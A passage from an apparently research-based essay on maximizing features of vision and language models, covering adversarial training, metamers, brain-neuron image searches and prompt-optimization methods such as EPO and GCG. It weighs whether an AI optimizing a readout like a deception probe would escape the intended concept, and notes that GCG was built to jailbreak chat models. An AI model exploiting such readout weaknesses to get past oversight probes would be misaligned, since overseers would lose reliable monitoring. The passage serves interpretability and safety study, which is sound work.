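Another approach is to start from a photograph, change one feature inside the network, and see what changes in the picture. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) developed this method in *From Activation to Intervention* for sparse autoencoder features in two vision models, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. Such features can be hard to tell apart by the photographs that activate them most because, for example, a pattern's presence and its density often occur together.

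These models represent each small patch of a picture by a list of activations, h. If a feature has activation z in that patch and direction w, Gu and colleagues replace h with

h′ = h + (γ − 1)zw

Setting γ to 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the feature's contribution, and 2 doubles it. The method scales the feature only in the patches where it is most active, then uses a separate network to turn the result back into a picture. This form of steering stays close to a real photograph because the rest of the representation doesn't change.

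The photographs that activated one feature most strongly showed birds with pale tail feathers, but it was unclear whether the feature responded to colour, the tail's position or flight. Amplifying the feature made the tail bright white, which suggested that it responded to colour.

To test whether such edits are good explanations, Gu and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, predict which of two similar photographs activated a feature more. They gave it different kinds of evidence about the feature. These are its accuracies for DINOv3 features on three of the four datasets:

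| Evidence | Birds (NABirds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text description | 62.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Top photographs | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Top photographs and edits | 68.2% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Top and low-activation photographs | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| All photographs and edits | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

Showing photographs with low activations helped much more than showing edits. When the language model already had photographs with high and low activations, edits improved its accuracy in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, but never by more than 1.8 points. The study didn't use optimized images as evidence, so it doesn't show which method explains features better. The network that generates the edits is also a learned prior, so it may add details of its own.

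The edits are also imprecise. When Gu and colleagues remeasured the features after editing, single patch features had moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time.

They did better with features that describe the whole image, at 87.0%, by changing a combination of patch features. Following the gradient directly worked badly for these features because changes larger than about 1% of the size of the image's representation ruined the picture and stopped raising the feature. The combination kept working at much greater strengths. So following the gradient can quickly lead outside the natural range, even when it changes a network's activations instead of pixels.

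### Failing far from the data, or lacking the concept

These results support the safety argument's warning about maximizing a readout, but weaken a claim that people often make alongside it. In the fooling circuit, unit A tracks feathers in photographs almost as well as F does, so a test on photographs would not reveal that maximizing A produces a donut. If ordinary readouts also depend on different activations at the extremes, their good record on natural data is weak evidence that high readings far from that data can be trusted.

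But the donut doesn't show that the network can't recognize feathers. Unit F is still there, and A relies on it for every photograph that E classifies correctly. The more separate the two kinds of processing are, the less we can infer from an odd image about whether the network has learned the concept.

If the network doesn't process optimized and natural images separately, as with u + 3v, the odd image shows what the readout also measures on natural images, but that measurement can still include the concept. Mistakes on natural inputs, such as the caption that mentioned an erased bird, are better evidence that a concept is missing.

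Real networks probably lie between complete separation and a single formula, since optimized images with priors did help people predict activations. How much this matters for an AI that optimizes a readout depends on where the routes separate. The layer comparison used only finished images, so it can't show whether inputs that score slightly above the natural range still take the same route as photographs.

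## Do other networks, and brains, have clearer maxima?

Most of the strange images so far came from standard image classifiers, which are trained only to label photographs correctly. If all learned features have maxima like these, the safety argument applies widely. But the images may be a side effect of how these networks were trained or searched, in which case different training or search methods could produce maxima that still contain the concept. Researchers have also tried to maximize the responses of detectors in animal brains, which provides evidence from outside computing.

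### Training against the worst small change

Small changes to an input rarely alter a robust network's answer. The usual way to make a network robust is adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss L, which measures how wrong the network's answer to input x is when the correct label is y. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write the adversarial version as

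min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The inner part finds the change δ, of size ε at most, that makes the network's answer as wrong as possible. The outer part adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even after that change. In practice, each round of training goes like this:

1. Take a batch of labelled photographs.
2. Follow the gradient of the loss for a few steps to alter each photograph, scaling the change back whenever it gets bigger than ε.
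3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered photographs, using the original labels.

Step 2 is almost the same as activation maximization, but it raises the loss instead of an activation and has to stay close to a photograph. The size of a change usually means its norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values. For a picture with 150,528 colour values, each between 0 and 1, a limit of ε = 3 allows an average change of about 0.008 per value, or about two of the 256 brightness levels.

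The two-coordinate example, in which u is the concept and v hardly varies, shows why this affects the maximum. In its two-class version, the best readout was u + 3v, with an accuracy of 85.2%, compared with 84.1% for u alone. If an adversary can move every input by up to 0.5, the worst move lowers the score by 0.5 times the length of the list of weights, a drop of 1.58 for u + 3v but only 0.5 for u. Accuracy then falls to about 32% for u + 3v and 69% for u. The most accurate weighted sum under this attack is roughly u + 0.06v, and the input of a fixed length that maximizes it has more than 99% of its squared length along u.

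The large weight on v disappears because moving an input along v is no harder for the adversary than moving it along u. This depends on someone's decision that moving an input by 0.5 in any direction should not change its label. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, say explicitly that the allowed changes are a prior chosen by people. Adversarial training builds this prior into the network, so the later search doesn't need one.

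### Maximizing robust networks

Tsipras and colleagues trained a robust network on a version of ImageNet with a few broad animal classes, such as dogs, frogs and insects. They used ε = 1 in training, then changed test photographs by up to ε = 40 to maximize the loss. The resulting images often looked like animals from a different class, while those made with a standard network looked like noisy copies of the originals.

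Engstrom and colleagues ran the closest test of activation maximization itself. They maximized single neurons in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 trained with ε = 3, without blurring, random transformations or a penalty for unnatural pictures. The search took 200 steps of size 1, so it could move a picture a distance of up to 200, far beyond the small changes used in training. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* puts the typical distance between two ImageNet pictures at about 130.

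For a standard ResNet-50, this search mostly produced meaningless patterns or pictures that still resembled the starting point. For the robust network, it produced recognizable features, such as stripes. A neuron's feature was the same whether the search started from a photograph or from noise, and it also appeared in the test photographs that activated the neuron most. Engstrom and colleagues judged these results by eye, but they included neurons picked at random, so the results don't depend on a few favorable examples.

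Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) measured the quality of such pictures in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. They raised the probability of an ImageNet class for 60 steps, staying within a distance of 40 of the starting picture, and compared the results with those of BigGAN, an image-generating network. The table gives FID, for which lower is again better, and the Inception Score, for which higher is better. The Inception Score rises when another classifier labels the pictures confidently and when the pictures cover many classes.

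| Pictures | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Maximized with a robust classifier | 259.0 | 36.0 |
| BigGAN | 233.1 | 7.4 |
| Real training photographs | 331.9 | – |

The robust classifier's pictures get the best Inception Score but a poor FID. Santurkar and colleagues explain that the pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which tend to fool other classifiers too, including the one used to compute the Inception Score. FID is therefore the fairer measure here, and by that measure the pictures are much worse than a good image generator's.

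Their search also had help from its starting pictures. Each was a random sample from a normal distribution fitted to photographs of the class, so it already had roughly the right colours in roughly the right places. Engstrom and colleagues' searches from noise are better evidence about where the maxima lie because they didn't have this help.

A recognizable maximum can also show that a network has learned the wrong thing. Santurkar and colleagues trained one robust classifier to tell horses from zebras, this time with a separate limit on the change to each colour value. When they maximized "horse" starting from pictures of zebras, the results were not plausible horses, and the classifier seemed to have associated horses with blue sky. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on faint patterns that people can't see, but a blue sky is easy to see, and no small change can remove it.

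People also respond to some of the patterns that robust networks use. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo trained networks with ε = 1, 3 or 10, then changed photographs by up to 30 to alter the networks' answers. People who saw the changed photographs for up to 0.8 seconds also changed their answers, but random changes of the same size had no effect. This result is good evidence that the robust networks had learned something close to what people see. It also means a fairly small, well-chosen change can mislead people.

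### What robustness costs

Robust networks are worse at labelling ordinary photographs. Engstrom and colleagues report these accuracies for ResNet-50:

| Training | Test photographs | Same photographs, changed by up to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, ImageNet | 76.13% | 0.13% |
| Robust, ImageNet | 57.90% | 35.16% |
| Standard, broad animal classes | 98.01% | 4.74% |
| Robust, broad animal classes | 92.39% | 81.91% |

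The ImageNet classifier that Santurkar and colleagues used was only 45% accurate, so the networks with the clearest maxima are not the ones that classify natural images most accurately.

Tsipras and colleagues argue that some of this loss may be unavoidable, and prove it for an artificial task. One feature agrees with the label 95% of the time. There are also many weak features, say 10,000, each with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of only 0.03 in the direction of the label. Each weak feature is nearly useless, but their average gives the right label more than 99% of the time. An adversary who can move every feature by 0.06 can make all the weak ones point to the wrong label. They prove that if a classifier is wrong on at most a fraction d of ordinary inputs, its accuracy under this attack is at most

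0.95d / (1 − 0.95) = 19d

A classifier that is 99% accurate therefore gets at most 19% right under attack. One that uses only the first feature gets 95% right with or without the attack. Ilyas and colleagues found weak features like these in photographs, in the form of predictive patterns that people can't see.

Making a classifier robust may reduce its accuracy less on real photographs than on this task. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that pictures from different classes are rarely close together in standard test sets, so a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust on them. It concludes that the trade-off comes from current training methods, not from image classification itself. The loss of accuracy also depends on ε. *MAGIC* (2022) uses a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained against only very small changes, which remains highly accurate and can still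 generate images.

Fort and Whitaker (2025) note in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, however, that adversarial training has helped on small datasets but that nobody has found a way to make large networks fully robust. They also note that researchers have built adversarial images that work on GPT-4, Claude and Gemini.

People in AI safety have disagreed for years about whether this will change. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes a 2018 exchange in which Eliezer Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to keep producing networks with "weird squiggles" that a powerful intelligence could find, however much computing power went into training. Paul Christiano thought that classifying every small variation correctly needs a bigger network and more data, and that adversarial training would probably work given enough of both. The essay's author thinks the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues somewhat favours Christiano.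 I agree, but the experiment only covers changes to pictures, up to a size of 30, which is very different from a search by a powerful intelligence.

One of the essay's commenters raises a harder problem. Adversarial training needs a rule for which changes to an input leave its correct label the same. For photographs, "any change smaller than ε" works well enough, but nobody has a similar rule for how good a situation is. People could judge strange situations instead, but collecting enough judgements would be slow, even if they were reliable.

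### Clear images from standard networks

We can also get recognizable pictures out of a standard network without retraining it. Fort and Whitaker do this with CLIP, again using a text as the readout. They build each picture by adding up layers of different resolutions, from a single pixel to 224 by 224, each stretched to full size:

I = ½ + ½ tanh( Σ_r resize(P_r) )

Here P_r is the layer with r by r pixels, and the tanh keeps colours between 0 and 1. The search adjusts all the layers at once to raise the CLIP score.

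In a simplified version with only two layers, one with 224 by 224 pixels and one with 112 by 112, and no tanh, each pixel in the coarse layer covers a block of four in the picture. If brightening any of the four would raise the score at a rate g, the coarse pixel's gradient is 4g. A step of gradient ascent then changes the block by g through the fine layer and by 4g through the coarse one, five times as much as with the fine layer alone. In a checkerboard, two of the four gradients are g and two are −g, so they cancel in the coarse layer and the pattern grows only through the fine one. More layers increase the advantage of broad shapes over fine patterns.

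The finest layer can still produce any picture, so the highest-scoring static is still a possible result. Like rescaling a picture's frequencies, this method only changes which high-scoring pictures the search reaches first.

When Fort and Whitaker optimized pixels directly, they got the usual noise. Randomly shifting the picture, adding noise to it and averaging over three CLIP models gave it some structure. When they also used the layers, 100 steps were enough to produce coherent scenes, such as a volcanic eruption in Iceland or Cambridge on a winter night. In these images, strength also fell with spatial frequency much as it does in photographs.

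So a standard network can give high scores to clear pictures as well as to static. But Fort and Whitaker judged their pictures by appearance and frequencies and did not compare the pictures' scores with those of static, so the maximum could still be static. Salvatore and colleagues had found noise that CLIP scored about twice as high as a typical matching photograph.

Fort and Whitaker also had to adjust what they were maximizing. They subtracted a multiple of the score for the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" to stop the search from spelling out the requested scene in the picture. CLIP apparently scores the written word "volcano" as a good match for a volcano, so a search can produce readable text without depicting the concept. Some CLIP models were also much worse than others at producing pictures, for no obvious reason.

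### Features inside an image generator

Diffusion models aren't trained to classify images, so they are a useful test of whether training on classification makes maxima unclear. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* maximizes features inside Stable Diffusion 1.5. Maximizing one sparse autoencoder feature produced clear human figures from several random starts. The training images that activated it most also contained people, in various artistic styles.

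Optimizing images for another feature produced colourful strokes from top left to bottom right. The training pictures that activated it most showed all sorts of objects arranged along the same diagonal, which is hard to notice without the optimized images. The optimized images mostly activated the feature to between 7 and 8, with one reaching 10.6, while its highest activation in normal use was 3 to 4. So the feature stayed recognizable at about twice its natural maximum or more.

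Single channels of the network did worse. Maximizing one produced a jumble of eyes, noses, paws and feathers at an activation of 14.3, compared with a normal range of 3 to 5. The training pictures that activated it most showed dogs, cats and bears, so the jumble may fairly summarize a channel that responds to animal parts in general.

A plain search from random values found no clear maximum for any channel or feature tested, only high-frequency noise. Clear images appeared only when the search started from a picture made by steering and used several penalties and filters. The researchers also chose their examples by eye, so the examples show that such features exist but not how common they are. Still, a network can evidently have noisy maxima without having learned to classify.

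Steering alone revealed little. For the human-figure feature, it mostly produced plain grey-blue pictures with no people in them. Unlike maximization, which is a search for what activates a feature, steering shows the feature's effects. A feature can respond to people without producing pictures of them when steered, so the plain pictures are weak evidence about whether this one represents people.

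### Inputs that match at ordinary activations

The strange inputs described so far had unusually high scores. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) found equally strange inputs without raising any activation above its natural level. They recorded the activations that a photograph produced in one layer of a network, then adjusted noise until it produced nearly the same activations. From that layer onwards, the network can hardly distinguish the resulting input, called a model metamer, from the photograph.

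The two-coordinate example also has metamers. The readout u + 3v gives a score of 2 both to (2, 0), a strong case of the concept, and to (−1, 1), where the concept is below average and v is 10 standard deviations from normal. A real metamer has to match a whole layer of activations, which is much harder than matching a single score.

Feather and colleagues made metamers for ten standard vision networks and asked people to sort them into 16 categories. People usually recognized the object in metamers from early layers, but they did little better than chance on those from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. The networks still gave the metamers the same labels as the original photographs. Similarly, in networks that recognize spoken words, metamers from late layers sounded like noise.

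Training on labels didn't cause the problem either. Feather and colleagues got similar results from networks trained without labels, which had learned to produce similar activations for different crops of the same picture. Training on images with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, didn't help.

Adversarial training made metamers from late layers much easier to recognize, though people still recognized them less well than photographs. Training on random changes of the same size had no such benefit. Penalizing roughness in the search also made a standard network's metamers easier to recognize, but not by as much.

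Across 26 vision networks, the correlation between a network's robustness and the clarity of its metamers was 0.73, but this mostly reflected the gap between networks with adversarial training and those without. Among 25 networks that all had adversarial training, it was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. One smoothed the picture before each step that shrinks it, and the other began with filters modelled on the visual cortex. The first network's metamers were much easier to recognize. So something about adversarial training makes metamers clearer, but resistance to small changes isn't the whole explanation.

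Metamers that people found hard to recognize were usually hard for other networks to recognize too. This suggests that much of the strangeness is specific to each network, and that comparing several networks might reveal it.

For the safety argument, metamers are in one way more worrying than maxima, because capping a readout at its highest natural value would rule out an extreme maximum but let every metamer through. But Feather and colleagues deliberately searched for a match, starting from noise. A process that starts from realistic inputs, with nothing pushing it away from them, might never reach one.

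### Supernormal stimuli

Animals can also respond more strongly to an artificial object than to the natural one, and biologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus. Newly hatched herring gulls peck at a red spot on their parent's bill to get food. Around 1950, Niko Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck found that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Oystercatchers will try to sit on an enormous artificial egg rather than their own.

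In these cases, the strongest known stimulus exaggerates a feature the animal normally relies on, such as redness, contrast or size. A person can see what the rod has in common with a bill, but it isn't a good example of a parent gull. The rod is more like the fragments and textures that simple priors produce than like static.

But biologists tried only a few objects, nearly all chosen because they resembled the real thing. If a gull chick responds even more strongly to some pattern of static, they would be very unlikely to have found it. Supernormal stimuli therefore show that brains can respond more strongly to something other than the natural object, even under very weak optimization pressure, but not that an animal's true maxima would be recognizable.

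Some of these stimuli arise by accident. In 1983, Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that male jewel beetles in Australia were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles, which were brown and shiny and had small bumps like those on a female's back. A new environment can therefore make a readout respond to something other than its target, even when nothing is optimizing the readout.

### Images made for single neurons

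Neuroscientists have used something much closer to activation maximization on neurons in living animals. They can't compute the gradient of a neuron's firing rate with respect to a picture, so one option is an evolutionary search guided by the neuron's responses. *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) describes a system that shows a macaque pictures from a generator, records how strongly a neuron fires, and uses a genetic algorithm to choose the next pictures. In 2019, Carlos Ponce and colleagues used this approach on neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, an area involved in recognizing objects. Some of the pictures resembled animals or people the monkeys knew, and others were patterns with no obvious name.

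The alternative is to train an artificial network to predict a neuron's responses, use that network's gradient to optimize an image, and show the image to the animal. In 2019, Pouya Bashivan and colleagues did this for neurons in V4, a middle stage of a monkey's visual system, and drove many of them beyond the levels that natural images had produced. The same year, Edgar Walker and colleagues used a similar method, called inception loops, in the primary visual cortex of mice. Their optimized images drove the neurons better than control images did, and contained more complex shapes than the striped patches that textbooks describe as ideal for these neurons. Similar shapes are common in natural scenes.

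These results are encouraging because the images excited real neurons, which would have been unlikely if the search had only exploited quirks of the artificial network. However, this check can't reveal strange stimuli that excite the neuron but not the network, because it filters them out.

A neuron's best image also depends on the generator used to make it. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* points out that the generator in common use can produce a vast range of contours, colours and textures that don't form any particular object. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues originally built this generator for artificial neurons. If a neuron's best image looks like an abstract pattern, this may be because the neuron responds most strongly to such patterns, or because the generator produces them more easily than whole objects.

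Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, separated these possibilities by running two searches at once for the same site in a monkey's brain. One used that texture-like generator and the other used BigGAN, which draws realistic objects. They showed each picture for a tenth of a second and measured the firing rate shortly afterwards. A search counted as successful if the firing rate rose significantly:

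| Area | Texture generator | Object generator |
|---|---|---|
| V1 (first visual area of the cortex) | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

When both searches succeeded in V4, the final firing rates averaged 90% of the session's peak with textures and 78% with objects. In the inferotemporal cortex, both averaged 82%.

The two best images for a site usually looked quite different but shared some detail. At one inferotemporal site, the texture search ended with a brown curved surface, and the object search ended with a bird-like creature on grass whose neck had a similar curve. Both images produced about the same firing rate. The curve seems to matter more than the bird, though someone who saw only the second image might call this a bird detector. The texture image can therefore contain the neuron's concept without containing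 a bird.

Wang and Ponce ran the same pair of searches on artificial networks, providing the most direct comparison between networks and brains. The artificial neurons reached higher activations with textures than with objects in every layer tested, even the final layer, which classifies objects. The gap in that layer was smaller in a robust ResNet-50. Neurons in the inferotemporal cortex showed no such preference on average. They responded more to the texture images at first, then more to the object images from about 110 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Most artificial vision networks have no equivalent of this later response.

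After successful searches with the object generator, Wang and Ponce also varied the best image in many independent directions. Of the 342 directions that clearly affected the firing rate, 52% gave a bell-shaped curve, with the rate falling on both sides of a peak, and only 12% gave a steady rise or fall. A readout like u + 3v has no such peak, because it keeps rising for as long as the search can increase v. A detector that responds less when a feature becomes too strong is less likely to drive a search to extremes. After less successful searches, steady slopes were more common than bell shapes, so a slope may only mean that the search hasn't reached the peak.

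These results don't prove that the brain's true maxima are clear. Searches in the inferotemporal cortex with the texture generator achieved most of their gain in about 22 rounds of 25 to 40 pictures, well under a thousand in total, while Gupta and colleagues needed about 50,000 tries per class to find static that AlexNet classified with high confidence. Both of Wang and Ponce's generators also could not produce most kinds of static.

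Engstrom and colleagues changed only the training, and Fort and Whitaker changed only the search. Either change replaced noise with something recognizable, so maximizing a learned feature does not have to produce noise. Wang and Ponce found a difference between neurons and networks when both searches used the same generators. The comparison with brains is less complete, though, because nobody has been able to search a living neuron's responses pixel by pixel, with no prior and as many tries as a network allows.

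## What happens when a language model's feature is pushed past its usual range?

The readouts that matter most for AI safety, such as probes for deception, come from language models, but almost all the evidence so far comes from images. Researchers can get a high activation from a language model's feature in three ways: they can find the natural text that activates it most, search for a prompt that activates it even more, or leave the text unchanged and add to the activation directly, which is called steering.

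A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers. Each layer adds to these numbers, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

### Sparse autoencoder features

Single neurons in language models are often hard to interpret. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They suspected superposition, so they trained a sparse autoencoder to separate the overlapping features. If x is the list of activations for one token, the autoencoder computes an activation f_i for each feature i and then tries to rebuild x from them:

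f_i(x) = max(0, w_i·x + b_i)

x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

Training adjusts the weights w_i, the offsets b_i and b, and the directions d_i to minimize the error in rebuilding x plus a penalty on the sum of the feature activations. The penalty keeps most activations at zero for any given token. Features usually far outnumber neurons. The run that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely had 4,096 features for 512 neurons.

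Each feature has a list of weights, w_i, that determines what activates it, and a direction, d_i, that it contributes to the rebuilt activations. A prompt search usually tries to raise the feature's activation, f_i, which depends on w_i, while steering with the same feature adds a multiple of d_i.

Bricken and colleagues used a model with a single layer. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and others to brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure.

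### Stronger activations in natural text

Templeton and colleagues tested whether text that activated a feature more strongly was a clearer example of its concept. For each of those four features, they took about 1,000 pieces of text that activated it and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well each piece matched the feature's description. The text with the strongest activations always matched well. Weaker activations were less specific. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, and the transport feature responded weakly to instructions about which holes to put parts through. Bricken and colleagues had seen the same pattern in features whose concepts are easy to check, such as Arabic script.

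Templeton and colleagues suggest that the activation may represent the model's confidence that the concept is present, or how central an example is to the concept. They suggest that weak activations may also come from overlapping features or a slightly wrong description of the feature. The researchers chose the four features because their meanings were straightforward, so the result doesn't show how often the pattern holds.

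In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated the test on a smaller scale with Llama 3.1, an open model. They wrote sentences at four levels of relevance to coffee, from quantum physics to a man sipping a cappuccino. A coffee feature in layer 18 activated more strongly at each successive level, and it also worked in German and Japanese.

A feature in layer 29, also labelled as referring to coffee, responded to the token "coff", including in "coffin". Another, supposedly about hazards and influential experiences, responded just as readily to the exposure of a photograph. In both cases a high activation clearly indicates something, but the label misidentifies it. A language model usually writes these labels after reading the feature's top examples, so a label can be wrong if those examples are too narrow.

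Even if every natural text that scored high on a feature were a case of its concept, we still wouldn't know whether maximizing the feature leaves the concept behind. In the earlier two-coordinate example, natural inputs with high scores were strong cases of the concept, and the readout's weakness appeared only when a search pushed v far outside its natural range. Even the highest-scoring natural examples can't reveal that weakness.

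### Why prompts are harder to search than pictures

Gradient ascent works on a picture because every pixel can change slightly, but a prompt can't be adjusted this way, since there is no token halfway between "dog" and "cat". With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 2 × 10⁵⁶ possible 12-token prompts, and changing one token in a prompt of that length gives 600,000 options.

One way around this is to optimize the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, then replace each list with that of the nearest real token. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, note that the activation can drop a lot after this replacement. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) adds that the results tend to lie outside the range of natural inputs, partly because a continuous search doesn't suit a discrete set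 of tokens.

Thompson and colleagues instead built on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method Zou and colleagues published in 2023 for getting chat models to comply with harmful requests. GCG represents each token as a list with one entry per token in the vocabulary, set to 1 for that token and 0 for the rest. The model can also process fractions in this list, so GCG can calculate the gradient of the score with respect to each entry. This estimates how much the score would rise if that entry's token replaced the current one. A single calculation gives these estimates for every position, but they are rough because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and swapping a token is a large change.

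### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

GCG alone usually produces gibberish. Thompson and colleagues' method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), adds a prior. For a prompt t and a feature activation f, it maximizes

f(t) − λH(t)

where H is the prompt's cross-entropy, the average of −log p over its tokens, and p is the probability that a language model gave each token after reading the ones before it. Predictable text has a low cross-entropy. Nobody knows in advance which λ will give the most useful prompt for a feature, so EPO uses eight values at once, from 0.1 to 10:

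1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens.
2. For each prompt, use the gradient to shortlist the 512 most promising tokens at every position.
3. Make 32 copies of each prompt, and in each copy replace one randomly chosen token with one from the shortlist.
4. Run all 256 new prompts through the model and measure their activation and cross-entropy.
5. For each of the eight values of λ, keep the prompt with the best total.
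6. Repeat for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, discard all the prompts but one, which helps the search escape from local maxima.

The result is a set of prompts that range from readable ones with a modest activation to garbled ones with a high activation.

Thompson and colleagues tried EPO on Pythia-12B, an open model. For comparison, 12-token pieces of its training text have an average cross-entropy of 3.7 and a standard deviation of 1.1, so they treat anything below 6 as roughly ordinary. One neuron in layer 10 responds to phrases that introduce examples. These are some of the prompts EPO found for it:

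| Prompt | Cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example | 3.48 | 7.34 |
| priced in relation to the previous price (ie example, if | 3.81 | 6.71 |
| Select Correspond with Source (For exampl, | 6.85 | 8.06 |
| Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example | 7.68 | 10.13 |
| following column: Thedate*KKril%). example, | 8.16 | 10.16 |

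The last two prompts are nonsense but still contain the concept. The search also combined cues, as in "ie for example", much as searches on images add extra pieces of bell pepper. At a cross-entropy of 4, EPO could produce activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than those of the best examples in 500 million tokens of training text, without the prompts becoming unreadable.

This neuron's meaning was clearer at high activations. Many unrelated prompts activated it up to about 5, but nearly all the prompts that activated it above 5 contained a phrase about examples. The meaning of a neuron in layer 3 never became clear. The prompts that activated it most, exceeding the natural maximum of 4.6, still mixed list numbers, words for components and the word "depending".

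EPO's advantage over natural text partly depends on allowing strange prompts. Thompson and colleagues also chose 50 random directions in each of seven layers and compared EPO with a scan of 100 million tokens. EPO reached higher values when it could use any prompt, but natural text did slightly better when they allowed only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6.

Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Prompt Optimization for SAE Feature Visualization*, applied EPO to sparse autoencoder features in two small models. Most of the resulting prompts contained the kind of text they expected. For one feature, the highest-scoring prompts mostly repeated the word "quite", which made the feature's word very clear but didn't form a sensible sentence. For another feature, which they had thought was about prohibition, EPO produced prompts about meetings, and they concluded that their first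 interpretation was wrong.

### ContextBench and ADAPT

In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) tested prompt searches on a larger set of 205 sparse autoencoder features from two models. They also made two new versions of EPO. EPO-Assist periodically has GPT-4o write new prompts based on the current ones. EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens that activate the feature most and has a text diffusion model rewrite most of the others. Both can change several tokens at once, which helps when any single change would make the prompt worse.

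The table shows their results for the 102 features from Gemma 2 2B, counting only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The last row is for GPT-4o, which wrote prompts after reading a description and the feature's top natural examples.

| Method | Features on which it beat natural text | Mean activation (natural maximum = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| EPO | 95% | 3.1 |
| EPO-Assist | 95% | 3.6 |
| EPO-Inpainting | 97% | 3.8 |
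| GCG | 69% | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 0.45 |

The averages are less reliable than the percentages because the scaling clearly went wrong for some features. One natural example scored 35, though none should score above 1 by this measure. The percentages show that short prompts can nearly always score higher than the best natural text in the collection.

It is less clear whether these prompts are readable. People's fluency ratings for a sample of texts had a correlation of 0.94 with cross-entropy, but a cross-entropy of 9 would be almost five standard deviations above the average for Pythia's training text. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the limit allows some very odd prompts. The raters also judged fluency, not whether the concept was present.

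Some high-scoring prompts showed that features were broader than their natural examples suggested. One feature's top natural examples mostly mentioned recent celebrities, but the search got higher activations with famous people from the past.

Another of Graham and colleagues' tasks shows a search losing the concept. The task was to rewrite one sentence in a story about a politician's healthcare plan so that the model would expect economists to find the plan "rash" instead of "sound". EPO wrote "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache." The readout was the model's score for the word "rash", and this sentence raised it by evoking the skin condition. Such double meanings were rare. In a sample of 20 stories, EPO used a double meaning in one and inserted the target word itself in eight.

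*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether the concept survives, because it used human ratings. Its method first builds promising prompts by adding tokens the model considers likely, then improves them in separate groups so that one early success doesn't take over the search. In tests on 486 features from Gemma 2 2B, it reached a higher activation than GCG on 70% of the features and a higher activation than EPO on 79%.

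GCG also beat EPO here, on 63% of the features, although it had lost badly in ContextBench. ContextBench discards prompts that are too garbled, whereas Cardoso and colleagues scored prompts only by activation and gave GCG six independent attempts.

For 60 features, three raters read an explanation and the top natural examples, then rated the optimized prompts from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious match). Among prompts from GCG, which has no fluency penalty, those with higher activations tended to get higher ratings (correlation 0.645). Nearly all the prompts that exceeded the natural maximum were interpretable. Adding a fluency penalty did not significantly change the ratings.

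This is the opposite of what usually happens with images, where a search without a prior produces static. The difference may arise partly because a ten-token prompt offers only ten choices, each a large change, while a search on an image can add up thousands of tiny ones. A longer prompt would give the search more choices.

The raters also knew what pattern to look for, which helped them a lot. A rating of 5 means that they could find the pattern, and a prompt can get a 5 even if it is useless as a piece of writing. One rater was an author of the paper.

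The true maxima could still be strange, because these searches are weak. Cardoso and colleagues found that the gradient predicted poorly which swaps would help, although the swaps it ranked highest included some of the largest gains. Different runs from the same starting prompt often ended at different activations. Thompson and colleagues ran 60 searches on the "example" neuron, and the best activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. A search whose results vary this much has probably not found the highest-scoring prompt.

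### Steering by different amounts

The usual form of steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the residual stream h:

h → h + αv

The steering direction v can come from a probe, a sparse autoencoder feature, or the difference between the average activations for text with the concept and text without it. The strength α can be any number, so steering restores the continuous control that prompts lack. But steering bypasses the input, so it tests only a feature's effects on later layers, and there may be no prompt that produces the steered activation h + αv.

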